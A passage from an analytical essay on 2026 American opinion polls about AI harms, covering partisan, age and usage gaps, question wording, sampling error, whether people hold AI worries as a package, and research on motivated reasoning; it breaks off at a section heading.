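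Worry about extinction followed a similar course. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares people by ideology instead of party, reported that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

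Trust in the institutions that might prevent harm has changed even more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew surveys from 2024 and February 2026. The table shows the percentage in each party with little or no confidence in each institution.

| | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2026 | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54 | 74 | 70 | 61 |
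| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59 | 65 | 60 | 53 |

Confidence in the government usually depends on who runs it, and the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. That explanation does not apply as directly to companies, because a new president does not change who runs them. The parties distrusted companies equally in 2024, but by 2026 they were 12 points apart.

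### Harm by harm

The most detailed party figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026. It asked what impact AI would have over the next ten years on the country as a whole and on six specific areas. The table, from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows the percentage who expected a somewhat or very negative impact. The last two columns give the gap between adults under 30 and those 65 or older, and the gap between people who had not used AI in the past month and those who had used it many times or almost every day. A positive gap means that Democrats, younger people or non-users were more negative.

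| Expected impact on | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Age gap | Use gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 58 | 37 | 21 | 32 | 8 |
| Employment and jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 | 19 | 1 |
| Education and skills | 46 | 33 | 13 | 22 | 18 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57 | 45 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Personal privacy and data security | 74 | 65 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
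| The United States overall | 41 | 36 | 5 | 17 | 25 |

Republicans are less negative than Democrats in every row, but they are not optimistic. Half of them expect AI to be bad for jobs, and 16% expect it to be good. On the environment, 37% expect harm, 17% expect benefit, and 29% expect equal amounts of each. The disagreement is mostly between people who expect harm and people who are neutral or unsure.

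Only the jobs question comes close to matching one of the four disputed claims. The environment question covers electricity and water, but also pollution, land and any good AI might do for conservation, so it is a proxy for the claim that AI uses too much energy. The question on online information is a weaker proxy for the claim that AI is unreliable, because respondents may be thinking of deliberately faked videos and propaganda rather than a chatbot's mistakes. Privacy and children's safety are not among the four claims, and the survey did not ask about extinction.

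A poll that asked about reliability more directly found almost no gap. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, in which 29% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats thought they could hardly ever trust information generated by AI, while 48% and 51%, respectively, thought they could trust it only some of the time. So Democrats expect AI to do more damage to the information people find online, but members of both parties trust what AI itself produces similarly little.

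In the same survey, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, a 17-point gap close to Annenberg's 16. But when Quinnipiac asked people with jobs how concerned they were that AI might make their own job obsolete, 24% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned. That is consistent with the small gap in the Gallup panel that Bloom and Makridis studied.

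The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported a different result, with 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Worry may be higher because losing some hours is a more modest fear than becoming obsolete, but it is hard to see why that would matter so much more to Democrats. Both surveys include few employed people from each party, so it is safer to conclude that the parties differ about the national job market than that they differ about their own prospects.

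In Annenberg's February–March survey, medical research was the only area in which most Americans expected AI to have a positive impact, including 57% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. If Democrats had simply come to dislike AI, they should have been more pessimistic than Republicans here too. The parties may agree because neither has made AI in medical research a political issue.

### Age and use of AI

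In several rows of the table, age or experience with AI separates people more than party does. Among adults under 30, 67% expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of those 65 or older. Non-users and heavy users differed by 25 points on AI's overall effect on the country, while the parties differed by 5. The contrast is greatest for medical research, where 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected a benefit, but the share was the same in both parties.

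These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the divisions by age and use relative to party, because comparing the ends of any scale makes the gap look larger. The age comparison leaves out everyone between the under-30s and the over-65s, whereas the two parties include almost all the respondents. Older people were also more often unsure about the environment (23% of those 65 or older, compared with 5% of those under 30).

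Age does not account for the party gap either. Suppose the share of people under 30 were ten points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share of people 65 or older ten points lower. These age groups differ by 32 points on the environment, so the difference in age makeup would produce a party gap of about 3 points (0.1 × 32), out of the 21 that Annenberg found. AI use explains even less, because Democrats and Republicans in the survey were about equally likely to be heavy users (33% and 34%).

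Heavy users may be more positive because they have found the tools helpful, or they may use the tools more because they were already positive. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Young people's worry about AI is also more recent than older people's. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reported that 55% of adults under 30 in Pew's June 2026 survey were more concerned than excited, up 24 points since 2021. Among people 30 and over, Pew Research Center noted, most of the rise came in the first two years of that period. Young people's worry about jobs is part of the reason. In Quinnipiac's survey, 81% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers and 57% of those born before 1946.

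But age groups can differ little when asked how concerned they are about AI in general. In the Quinnipiac survey, 35% of Generation Z and 39% of baby boomers were "very concerned" about AI, while the parties were 21 points apart, at 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. Young adults may be more worried about particular things while also seeing more to gain. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reported that they were more likely than older Americans to expect AI to bring economic gains for everyone, and also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on.

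### Data centres near home

Opinion on data centres changed faster in 2026 than opinion on almost anything else about AI. In Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% in February–March to 61% in June–July.

| | February–March | June–July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats opposed | 57 | 69 | +12 |
| Republicans opposed | 39 | 54 | +15 |
| Party gap | 18 | 15 | −3 |

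Among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed in both waves, opposition rose by 12.5 points. They made up most of the respondents, so the change reflects people changing their answers, not a difference in who was surveyed. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country did not change significantly (42% to 39%), so people were not simply turning against AI in general.

Republicans moved at least as far as Democrats, and the party gap stayed about the same. The POLITICO poll described by Long and Blaeser had found attitudes to data centres becoming more polarized over six months. Annenberg's figures suggest that this was not a steady trend, at least on whether to build one nearby. By the summer, a majority of Republicans opposed a project that their own president was promoting. A local question differs from a national one because residents may care about noise, bills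 and water whatever their party thinks of AI. In Quinnipiac's survey, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise.

### Environmental harm and human control

Among the harms, the parties differ most on the environment and very little on keeping AI under human control. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said human control should be extremely or very important to the government in its approach to AI, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Labow reported that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held each view. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that Democrats gave more importance to minimising environmental harm and Republicans to competing with other countries.

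Some of this agreement comes from the question. Almost nobody wants AI to escape human control, so asking whether preventing it is important leaves little to disagree about. Environmental protection involves a familiar trade-off with growth and jobs, which Democrats and Republicans disagreed about long before AI. People who agree on a goal can also disagree about how to reach it. Fox News (2026) reported that 83% of Democratic and 77% of Republican voters wanted to prioritise protecting the public interest, yet six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries on AI rules and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

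Believing that AI is dangerous differs from wanting safeguards against it, and the evidence on belief conflicts. In YouGov's 2026 figures, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. But in a June 2026 poll of 1,033 registered voters by the consultancy Narrative Strategies, 50% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats picked "humans losing control of powerful AI systems" from a list of concerns. The Republican lead is small enough to be chance, so it is fair to treat the parties as level. The two polls are not directly comparable, because losing control need not mean extinction and YouGov's figures are split by ideology rather than party.

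### How wording changes a gap

Poll results on AI and extinction vary widely with the wording of the question. In September 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In March, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming AI, 41% were concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans (YouGov, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*).

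Asking people how concerned they are about a harm is different from asking how likely they think it is. A parent may be very concerned about a child being kidnapped while knowing that it almost never happens. If Democrats and Republicans had the same estimate of the odds but one group used the word "concerned" more freely, a poll about concern would seem to show a gap in belief that did not exist.

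The size of the gap also depends on which answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's March survey, the party gap in those "very concerned" about AI was 21 points. Adding those "somewhat concerned" brings the totals to 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans, a gap of 11 points. YouGov's 24-point gap in September is also based only on the top category, people who called the risks "very serious".

The gaps are even smaller when polls ask people to tick their concerns on a list. In the Narrative Strategies poll, 50% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans ticked job losses, and 35% and 34% ticked bias, errors or unfair treatment. Annenberg found a 16-point gap on jobs by asking everyone to rate the effect. Ticking a box shows only that something concerns a person, so a Republican who expects mild job losses and a Democrat who expects severe ones may tick the same box.

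In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 9 points. On a similar question in AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. The difference between the two gaps comes almost entirely from Republicans. Their opinion may have shifted over the summer, or the two organisations' panels and question wording may have affected Republicans' answers differently. Settling this would take a series of polls from a single pollster.

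The size of the gap also depends on how a survey defines party membership. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published its spring survey in May and again in August, alongside its summer results, using the same answers but a slightly different method of assigning people to parties. In the May version, 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the country, a gap of 12 points. In the August version, the figures were 45% and 38%, a gap of 7 points. On medical research, the figures changed from 56% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans to 57% of both.

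### Sampling error

A poll's headline margin of error applies to the whole sample, and the margin for each party is larger. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports margins of plus or minus 3.7 points for all 1,165 adults surveyed, 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents.

The margin on the gap between two parties is larger again, because both figures may be off. If the errors are independent, it is the square root of the sum of the squares:

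√(5.4² + 6.0²) ≈ 8.1 points.

In a poll of that size, a gap of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. For Annenberg's summer survey, the threshold is about 7.5 points, calculated from its sample sizes and weighting adjustment. The gaps on the environment, jobs, education and online information are clearly larger. The 9-point gaps on privacy and children's safety are only just above the threshold, and the 5-point gap on the country as a whole is below it.

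The age comparison also needs caution. Annenberg interviewed 213 people under 30 and 289 aged 65 or over, so the age gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. The 32-point age gap on the environment is real, but the data don't show with confidence that it is larger than the 21-point party gap. On the overall effect, the 25-point gap between heavy users and non-users is safely larger than the 5-point gap between the parties.

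### Gaps on other issues

Americans are still less divided over AI than over other contested issues. In a 2025 survey by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about the environmental effects of AI and of several industries known for high emissions. The gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points (*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*).

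Annenberg's spring survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but the gap on prescription drug prices was 66 points, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76. The question measures what people think of Harris and Trump at least as much as what they think of AI. A better sign of how unsettled the issue was is that 24% of respondents thought the two would have been about the same on AI, the highest share for any issue.

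The parties are about as far apart on AI regulation as they are on the most divisive harm. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought it was not doing enough. Majorities of both parties wanted more regulation, even though for Republicans this meant criticising an administration of their own party.

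By a rough comparison, the parties are much less divided over whether AI will harm the environment than over climate change. If we treat each answer as yes or no, the 21-point gap on AI corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between party and answer, compared with 0.65 in Kahan's climate data. Yes-or-no answers give lower correlations than the finer scales Kahan used, so the true difference between the two issues is smaller than these numbers suggest, though still considerable.

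### Other countries

Party comparisons outside the United States are scarcer. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew asked the same question about concern and excitement in 25 countries in 2025. About half of adults in Italy and Brazil were more concerned than excited, the same as in the United States, while the shares in Britain, Germany and Canada were lower. Italy and Brazil have quite different party systems from the American one, so a country can become this worried about AI without two polarized parties. The national totals do not show whether voters on the left and right of those countries disagree. Where several parties compete, there is no single partisan gap to measure, so researchers would have to compare people by where they fall on a left-right scale.

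## Do people accept or reject the claims as a package?

Researchers who have compared each person's answers about different AI harms agree that people who worry about one harm usually worry about others. Most of them also found that party had little to do with this pattern, at least up to 2025. Party averages in a poll can't show whether the worries go together, because Democrats could worry more than Republicans about AI's effect on both jobs and the environment without the same Democrats worrying about both. No study has yet measured beliefs about energy use, jobs, reliability and extinction in the same people.

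### Constraint

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of constraint in a 1964 essay, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. He compared candidates for Congress with ordinary voters and found that a candidate's view on one issue predicted their other views much better than a voter's did. Few voters had anything like a consistent liberal or conservative outlook.

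Converse described three ways beliefs become tied together. Logic connects some of them. For example, nobody can consistently want lower taxes, higher spending and a smaller deficit all at once. A shared outlook connects others, as when someone who distrusts large companies expects the worst of whatever they sell. People can also pick up beliefs together because the same politicians, friends and news outlets pass them on together. Converse thought many people learn which opinions go together without learning why. A package of AI claims acquired in this third way would be the strongest candidate for an identity marker.

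DellaPosta (2020), in *Pluralistic Collapse*, extended the idea from a few issues to the whole range of American opinion. The study used 44 years of answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, to map nearly 15,000 pairs of opinions as a network. Earlier researchers had looked for existing divisions growing sharper and found little evidence of it. DellaPosta found that divisions had spread to more issues, as previously unconnected opinions became linked. The growing importance of party and ideology explained only part of the trend. This matters because disagreements that cut across each other help limit conflict. Two neighbours who disagree about taxes have a reason to stay on good terms if they agree about schools.

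If four yes-or-no claims each divide the public in half, and a person's view of one has no bearing on the others, then (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, of people would accept all four, and another 6.25% would reject all four. So 12.5% would accept or reject the whole set by chance. That share would be higher if people treated the claims as a package.

Suppose the public is split into two equal camps. Members of one accept each of four claims with probability 0.85, and members of the other with probability 0.15. If answers within each camp are independent, about 52% of people accept all four claims or none (0.85⁴ + 0.15⁴), and any two of the beliefs correlate at (0.85 − 0.15)², or 0.49.

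The last column of the table replaces the camps with parties that are assumed to differ by 21 points on each of the four claims, with no other link between the claims. Democrats and Republicans differed by that much in summer 2026 on whether AI would harm the environment, the widest gap on any harm in Annenberg's survey.

| | No link between claims | Two camps (85% and 15%) | Two parties 21 points apart |
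|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all four | 6.3% | 26.1% | 7.9% |
| Accept three | 25.0% | 19.0% | 25.0% |
| Accept two | 37.5% | 9.8% | 34.3% |
| Accept one | 25.0% | 19.0% | 25.0% |
| Accept none | 6.3% | 26.1% | 7.9% |
| Correlation between any two beliefs | 0 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Party gaps of the present size would therefore produce almost no correlation among beliefs about AI by themselves. If those beliefs correlate at much more than 0.04, something other than party accounts for most of the correlation.

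### Worry about AI in general

People who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about others. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey, in which 403 Americans rated how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, including job losses, misinformation, scams, handing control to AI systems and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Every pair of concerns correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.48. A single underlying factor accounted for about 50% of the variation. This is nearly the same finding in another form, because with 16 questions and an average correlation of 0.48, one factor should account for roughly (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51%.

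That average almost exactly matches the figure for the two camps in the example, but the respondents did not form two camps and differed mainly in how worried they were. Three quarters averaged above "somewhat concerned", and respondents' political leanings did not predict their overall level of concern.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found the same thing in a survey of 1,330 American adults in May 2024. They deliberately asked about eight varied concerns, from a robot that recommends cancer treatment to kindergarten children who prefer robot kittens to other children. The answers still formed one scale with an alpha of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46. Answers to five questions about whether AI would be good or bad for jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life were even more strongly related, with an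 implied correlation of about 0.7.

Palm and colleagues also tested what predicted concern. On their seven-point scale, Republicans scored 0.03 points higher than people who belonged to neither party, and Democrats scored 0.01 lower, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. People who had used tools like ChatGPT were less worried, as were people who thought science can overcome almost any problem. People who wanted scientists to understand all the risks before releasing new AI were more worried. The comparison may understate the effect of party because it holds these attitudes constant, and party may influence them. But if party had a strong effect, some difference would probably have remained.

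### Groups with similar patterns of answers

An average correlation can hide groups that combine the claims in different ways. Latent class analysis, a method for finding such groups, assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, that each group has its own probability of giving each answer, and that within a group one answer does not help predict another. It then searches for the groups that best fit the data. In the two-camp example, it would find two groups, each with half the people.

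In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) applied the method to a Pew survey of 5,255 American adults from August 2024. Respondents rated their concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses. They also answered questions about excitement about AI, trust in it and regulation. Rafe and colleagues settled on four classes of respondents.

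| Class | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread across the scale, with about half "not too" or "not at all" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |

On the six concerns, the four classes seem to differ mainly in how worried they are overall, although Rafe and colleagues regard them as qualitatively distinct groups. No class worries a lot about job losses and little about inaccuracy, or the reverse. The shared answer scale may have exaggerated this pattern, since some people choose the top answer whatever the subject. The model's assumption that answers within a class are unrelated failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Choosing four classes also involved judgement, because the fit kept improving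 up to seven, the most the team tried.

People in the Extreme Alarm class were also the most likely to call speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel serious problems where they lived. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to general worldviews that shape how people see every kind of risk. A simpler possibility is that some people are more anxious than others, or answer more emphatically. Either way, part of what looks like a package of beliefs about AI is not specific to AI.

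Party did little to predict which class a person belonged to. Ten characteristics, including party, ideology, age, education and income, gave a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means no help in predicting class and 1 means perfect prediction. Republicans had 1.2 times the odds of Democrats of being in the Extreme Alarm class rather than the Concerned Pragmatists. If 40 of every 100 Democrats in those two classes were in Extreme Alarm, about 44 of every 100 otherwise similar Republicans would be. When Rafe and colleagues analysed the parties separately, they found nearly the same four classes in each.

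Rafe and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 survey of 2,700 American adults, in which Bao and colleagues found five groups. A third of respondents were negative about AI, 28.5% were ambivalent and 24% were tepid. The other two groups each made up less than 8%. Demographics predicted little there either, and Bao and colleagues judged that attitudes to AI were not yet openly political.

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues found a closer link with politics. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, they asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose economically from the technology. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, dates the survey to November 2023 and names the four types of people that the team found:

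- Complementers, who think AI will make workers more capable;
- Substituters, who think it will replace them;
- Skeptics, who doubt that it will have the effects people promise;
- Uncertains, who do not know.

The boundary between the last two is unclear because *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of Magistro's next project, describes the Skeptics as people without decisive views.

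Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI, while Complementers preferred retraining and insurance against lost wages. The beliefs were also correlated with how people voted, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that these beliefs already divide voters along party lines. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes voters as already sorting themselves into camps. But a single survey can show only that beliefs and votes were correlated in late 2023, not that anyone had changed either one.

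The results may differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Palm et al. and Rafe et al. mostly measured worry, while Borwein et al. measured beliefs about who gains and loses and connected them to policy. A question about taxing automation brings in old disagreements about taxes. Even so, the Substituters' preferences do not match either American party well, since Democrats are usually keener to regulate business and Republicans to limit immigration. Magistro's new project should help by surveying 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months and testing whether beliefs change differently in each party.

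Position in society may matter as much as party. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* used latent classes to compare parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. Politicians most often thought AI would complement workers, and they favoured long-term responses. Citizens were more likely to expect it to replace them and wanted protection against immediate harm. The gap remained after adjusting for differences in the make-up of the two groups. Politicians were more sceptical of the economic benefits in places where automation had already affected many jobs, so experience seems to influence these beliefs too.

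### The missing survey

These studies cover different parts of the dispute, so the table shows which of the four claims, or a near equivalent, each team asked about. It includes two surveys discussed earlier: the survey of 1,800 Americans in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* and Annenberg's summer 2026 poll.

| Survey | Energy or environment | Jobs | Reliability | Extinction or loss of control |
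|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* | no | yes | no | no |
| Palm and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
| Rafe and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
| Travis M. | no | yes | partly (misinformation) | yes |
| *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* | no | yes | no | yes |
| Annenberg, summer 2026 | yes | yes | partly (online information) | no |

No study that measured how closely the answers correlated included energy, although the parties differ most on environmental harm. Travis M. notes that worry about data centres' energy and water use was becoming more common while the survey was under way, too late to be included. Energy is the claim most likely to have joined the others through politics, if any has, but the published correlations cannot show whether it did. Annenberg's data come closest to testing this, because the same 1,320 people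 answered questions on the environment, jobs and online information. Anyone with the individual responses could calculate the correlations, including separately for each party.

### An experiment on energy messages

Correlations also don't show whether changing one belief would change the others. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this with claims about AI and energy. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans, recruited online, to five groups of about 430. One group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The other two read that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries, and that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. For each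 message, one group was told that it came from a scientist and the other that it came from a news article.

Participants then gave their views on scales from −100 to +100. The table shows the average in the group that read nothing and how far each message moved people from that average. An asterisk marks differences small enough to be due to chance.

| | No message | Positive message | Negative message |
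|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | 32.8 | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| AI's effect on my life | 36.8 | +3.3* | −5.7 |
| AI's effect on my work | 31.4 | −2.3* | −5.7 |
| My future use of chatbots | 25.9 | −0.6* | −9.3 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2* | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
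| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | −47.3 | +8.0 | −4.1* |

The negative message was about electricity, but it also lowered people's expectations for humanity, by about a third as much as it lowered their expectations for the environment. The positive message, about heating buildings, had no such effect on views of humanity, life or work. It did make people more willing to pay for a chatbot, which has little to do with heating. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people treat quite different technologies as one thing called AI.

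The spread of the effect across beliefs does not by itself show that people accept the claims as a package. Someone who learns that AI will damage the environment has good reason to expect less from it for humanity, because people live in the environment. The effect on views about people's own work would be hardest to justify by inference, and the evidence for it is weak. When Brodeur and colleagues leave out their adjustments for personal characteristics, the only effects of the negative message in the table that remain statistically significant are those on views about the environment and humanity and on future chatbot use, and the drop for humanity shrinks to 7.7 points.

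The two messages may also have had different effects because of their wording. The negative text was about AI in general and the positive one was about buildings, so the positive text gave readers less reason to change their minds about anything else. Participants answered straight after reading, and the study did not test whether the effects lasted a week. Brodeur and colleagues did not analyse the results by party, so the experiment cannot show whether the spread was greater among Democrats. Scientists and journalists had nearly the same effect (−28.4 and −30.4 on the environment), but neither spoke for a party, so this was a limited test of how much the source matters.

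### The tension test

Another way to tell whether inference or a general attitude explains people's beliefs is to look at claims that count against each other. For example, unreliable AI threatens fewer jobs. People who think AI is very inaccurate should worry less about unemployment if they infer one belief from the other, but more if a general dislike of AI drives both.

Existing data favour the second pattern. In the Pew survey, concern about inaccurate information was associated with concern about job losses, with a Cramér's V of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The association between concerns about job losses and bias, which are not in tension, was about as strong (0.33). Cramér's V does not show the direction of an association, but in the classes, the people most worried about inaccurate information were also the most worried about job losses.

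In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 79% of Democrats trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 78% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Those figures add up to 157%, so at least about 57% of Democrats must have held both views. For Republicans the figures were 77% and 61%, so the minimum was about 38%. But trusting AI some of the time is different from thinking it useless. If we count only those who hardly ever trust it, the minimum falls to about 6% for Democrats and zero for Republicans.

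People who hold both beliefs also have good replies:

- Employers may replace workers with a poor tool anyway, because it is cheap or because they overestimate it.
- A tool can make many mistakes and still cost jobs if a few people can check its work. If ten translators become two who correct a machine's drafts, eight jobs have gone.
- The tool may be bad now and good later. Unreliability is a claim about the present, while fear for jobs is mostly a forecast.
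- Concern about inaccurate information may be about chatbots that answer questions on the news, and concern about jobs about quite different software.

A person can consistently doubt that AI can do people's jobs and expect it to cause mass unemployment. The two beliefs contradict each other only if the person also thinks that AI will never be able to do the work and that employers won't be tempted to replace workers with it anyway. Similarly, an enthusiast who expects AI to do almost any job but sees no risk to employment must also believe something else, usually that new kinds of work will appear.

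Borwein and colleagues found that a significant part of the public believes AI will both replace workers and harm consumers. The tension between these beliefs is milder. Firms usually automate to cut costs, and competition tends to pass some of the savings on to customers. Here too, both beliefs can be true, since a dominant firm can keep the savings or let quality fall.

An experiment could separate the explanations better than any correlation. Researchers could tell a random half of participants, truthfully, that AI error rates have fallen sharply on some task, and then ask everybody about jobs. People who reason from one belief to the other should become more worried about unemployment, because a better tool is a stronger competitor. People whose answers follow their general attitude to AI should become less worried, because they have heard something good about it. Since these effects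 go in opposite directions, even a modest change would be informative. Some people will respond each way, though, and their responses could cancel out in the average, so the researchers would also need to ask participants for their reasons. Liu and Moore's (2025) findings suggest that such a mixture is likely. People's trust in AI and their judgements of its fairness depended on how positive they felt about AI in general, but also on their political and moral beliefs and on whether those beliefs suited the particular use.

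### Guessing someone's politics from their view of AI

Even if the claims are only loosely linked, they could work as an identity marker if other people read them as a package. There is almost no direct evidence on whether people do. Scaduto lists guesses about people based on their lifestyle preferences among the least studied, and using a chatbot is closer to a lifestyle preference than to a policy position.

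The nearest experiments are about people's reputations among managers and colleagues at work. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes four, with more than 4,400 participants, on how people expect to be judged for using AI and how observers actually judge them. A social penalty for using AI is one ingredient of an identity marker, but an employee can hide chatbot use to avoid looking lazy, without any political motive.

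A person's views on AI harms are only weak evidence of their party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment. Among equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 61% of the people who hold this view would therefore be Democrats (58/(58 + 37)). Among those who also expect AI to be bad for jobs, the share would be about 67%, assuming that the two answers are independent within each party. If the answers go together within each party, as other AI concerns do, the second answer would raise the share by less. Frequent use of AI doesn't indicate party, because heavy users made up a third of each party.

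## Why do people's factual beliefs follow their group?

In 2026 the American parties moved apart on several questions about AI, most of all on whether it will harm the environment. Researchers have studied the same pattern in older disputes, mainly over climate change and guns, and offer four explanations. People may reason their way towards whatever their group believes. They may reason honestly but start from different information. They may tell pollsters things they don't believe. Or they may doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the usual remedy. More than one explanation can apply to the same person, so it matters how much of a partisan gap each one accounts for.

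### Reasoning to stay in the group

If people disagreed about climate change because they knew too little science, those who knew more would agree with each other more. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 10, answered basic science questions and solved mathematical word problems.

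The researchers grouped people by their values rather than their party. "Hierarchical individualists" respect rank and dislike interference with business, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and collective responsibility. On average, the individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 and the egalitarians at 7.4. Egalitarians with higher science and maths scores were slightly more worried (a correlation of 0.08), while individualists with higher scores were slightly less worried (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the people with the highest scores, and this was also true for nuclear power.

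This finding is often quoted without its effect size. Science and maths scores explained about 1% of the variation in concern within each group. The average gap between the groups was more than four points, and going from one standard deviation below the average score to one above it would widen that gap by about one point. The study is good evidence that knowledge doesn't close the gap, but much weaker evidence that knowledge widens it.

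Kahan's explanation was identity-protective cognition, in which people weigh evidence to keep their standing in a group. A survey can't show how people weigh evidence, so Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. For some people the study was about a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The following numbers, which *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* uses to explain the task, show why it is hard.

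| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Kahan and colleagues showed participants a table of crime figures for cities with and without gun control. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The table favours gun control, because crime rose in 75% of the cities that had it and 84% of those that didn't. But most people notice that 223 is much bigger than 75, or bigger than 107, and conclude that gun control increases crime. For half the participants, they swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer without changing the arithmetic.

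Overall, 59% of participants misread the table. In the skin-cream versions, people who were good with numbers did better, and politics made no difference. In the gun versions, people were more likely to read the table correctly when the data supported their side than when it contradicted it. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who had answered three questions correctly on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers), and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly.

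Numeracy helped people read the data correctly mainly when the correct answer supported their side. A numerate liberal Democrat was 32 points more likely than a less numerate one to see that the data favoured the ban, but only 11 points more likely to see that they counted against it, and the 11-point difference could be due to chance. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people accept a quick reading of the data when it suits them and do the arithmetic when it doesn't, which they called motivated numeracy. They estimated that numeracy widened the gap by 20 points, but the margin of error was 16 points.

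### Why conforming can be rational

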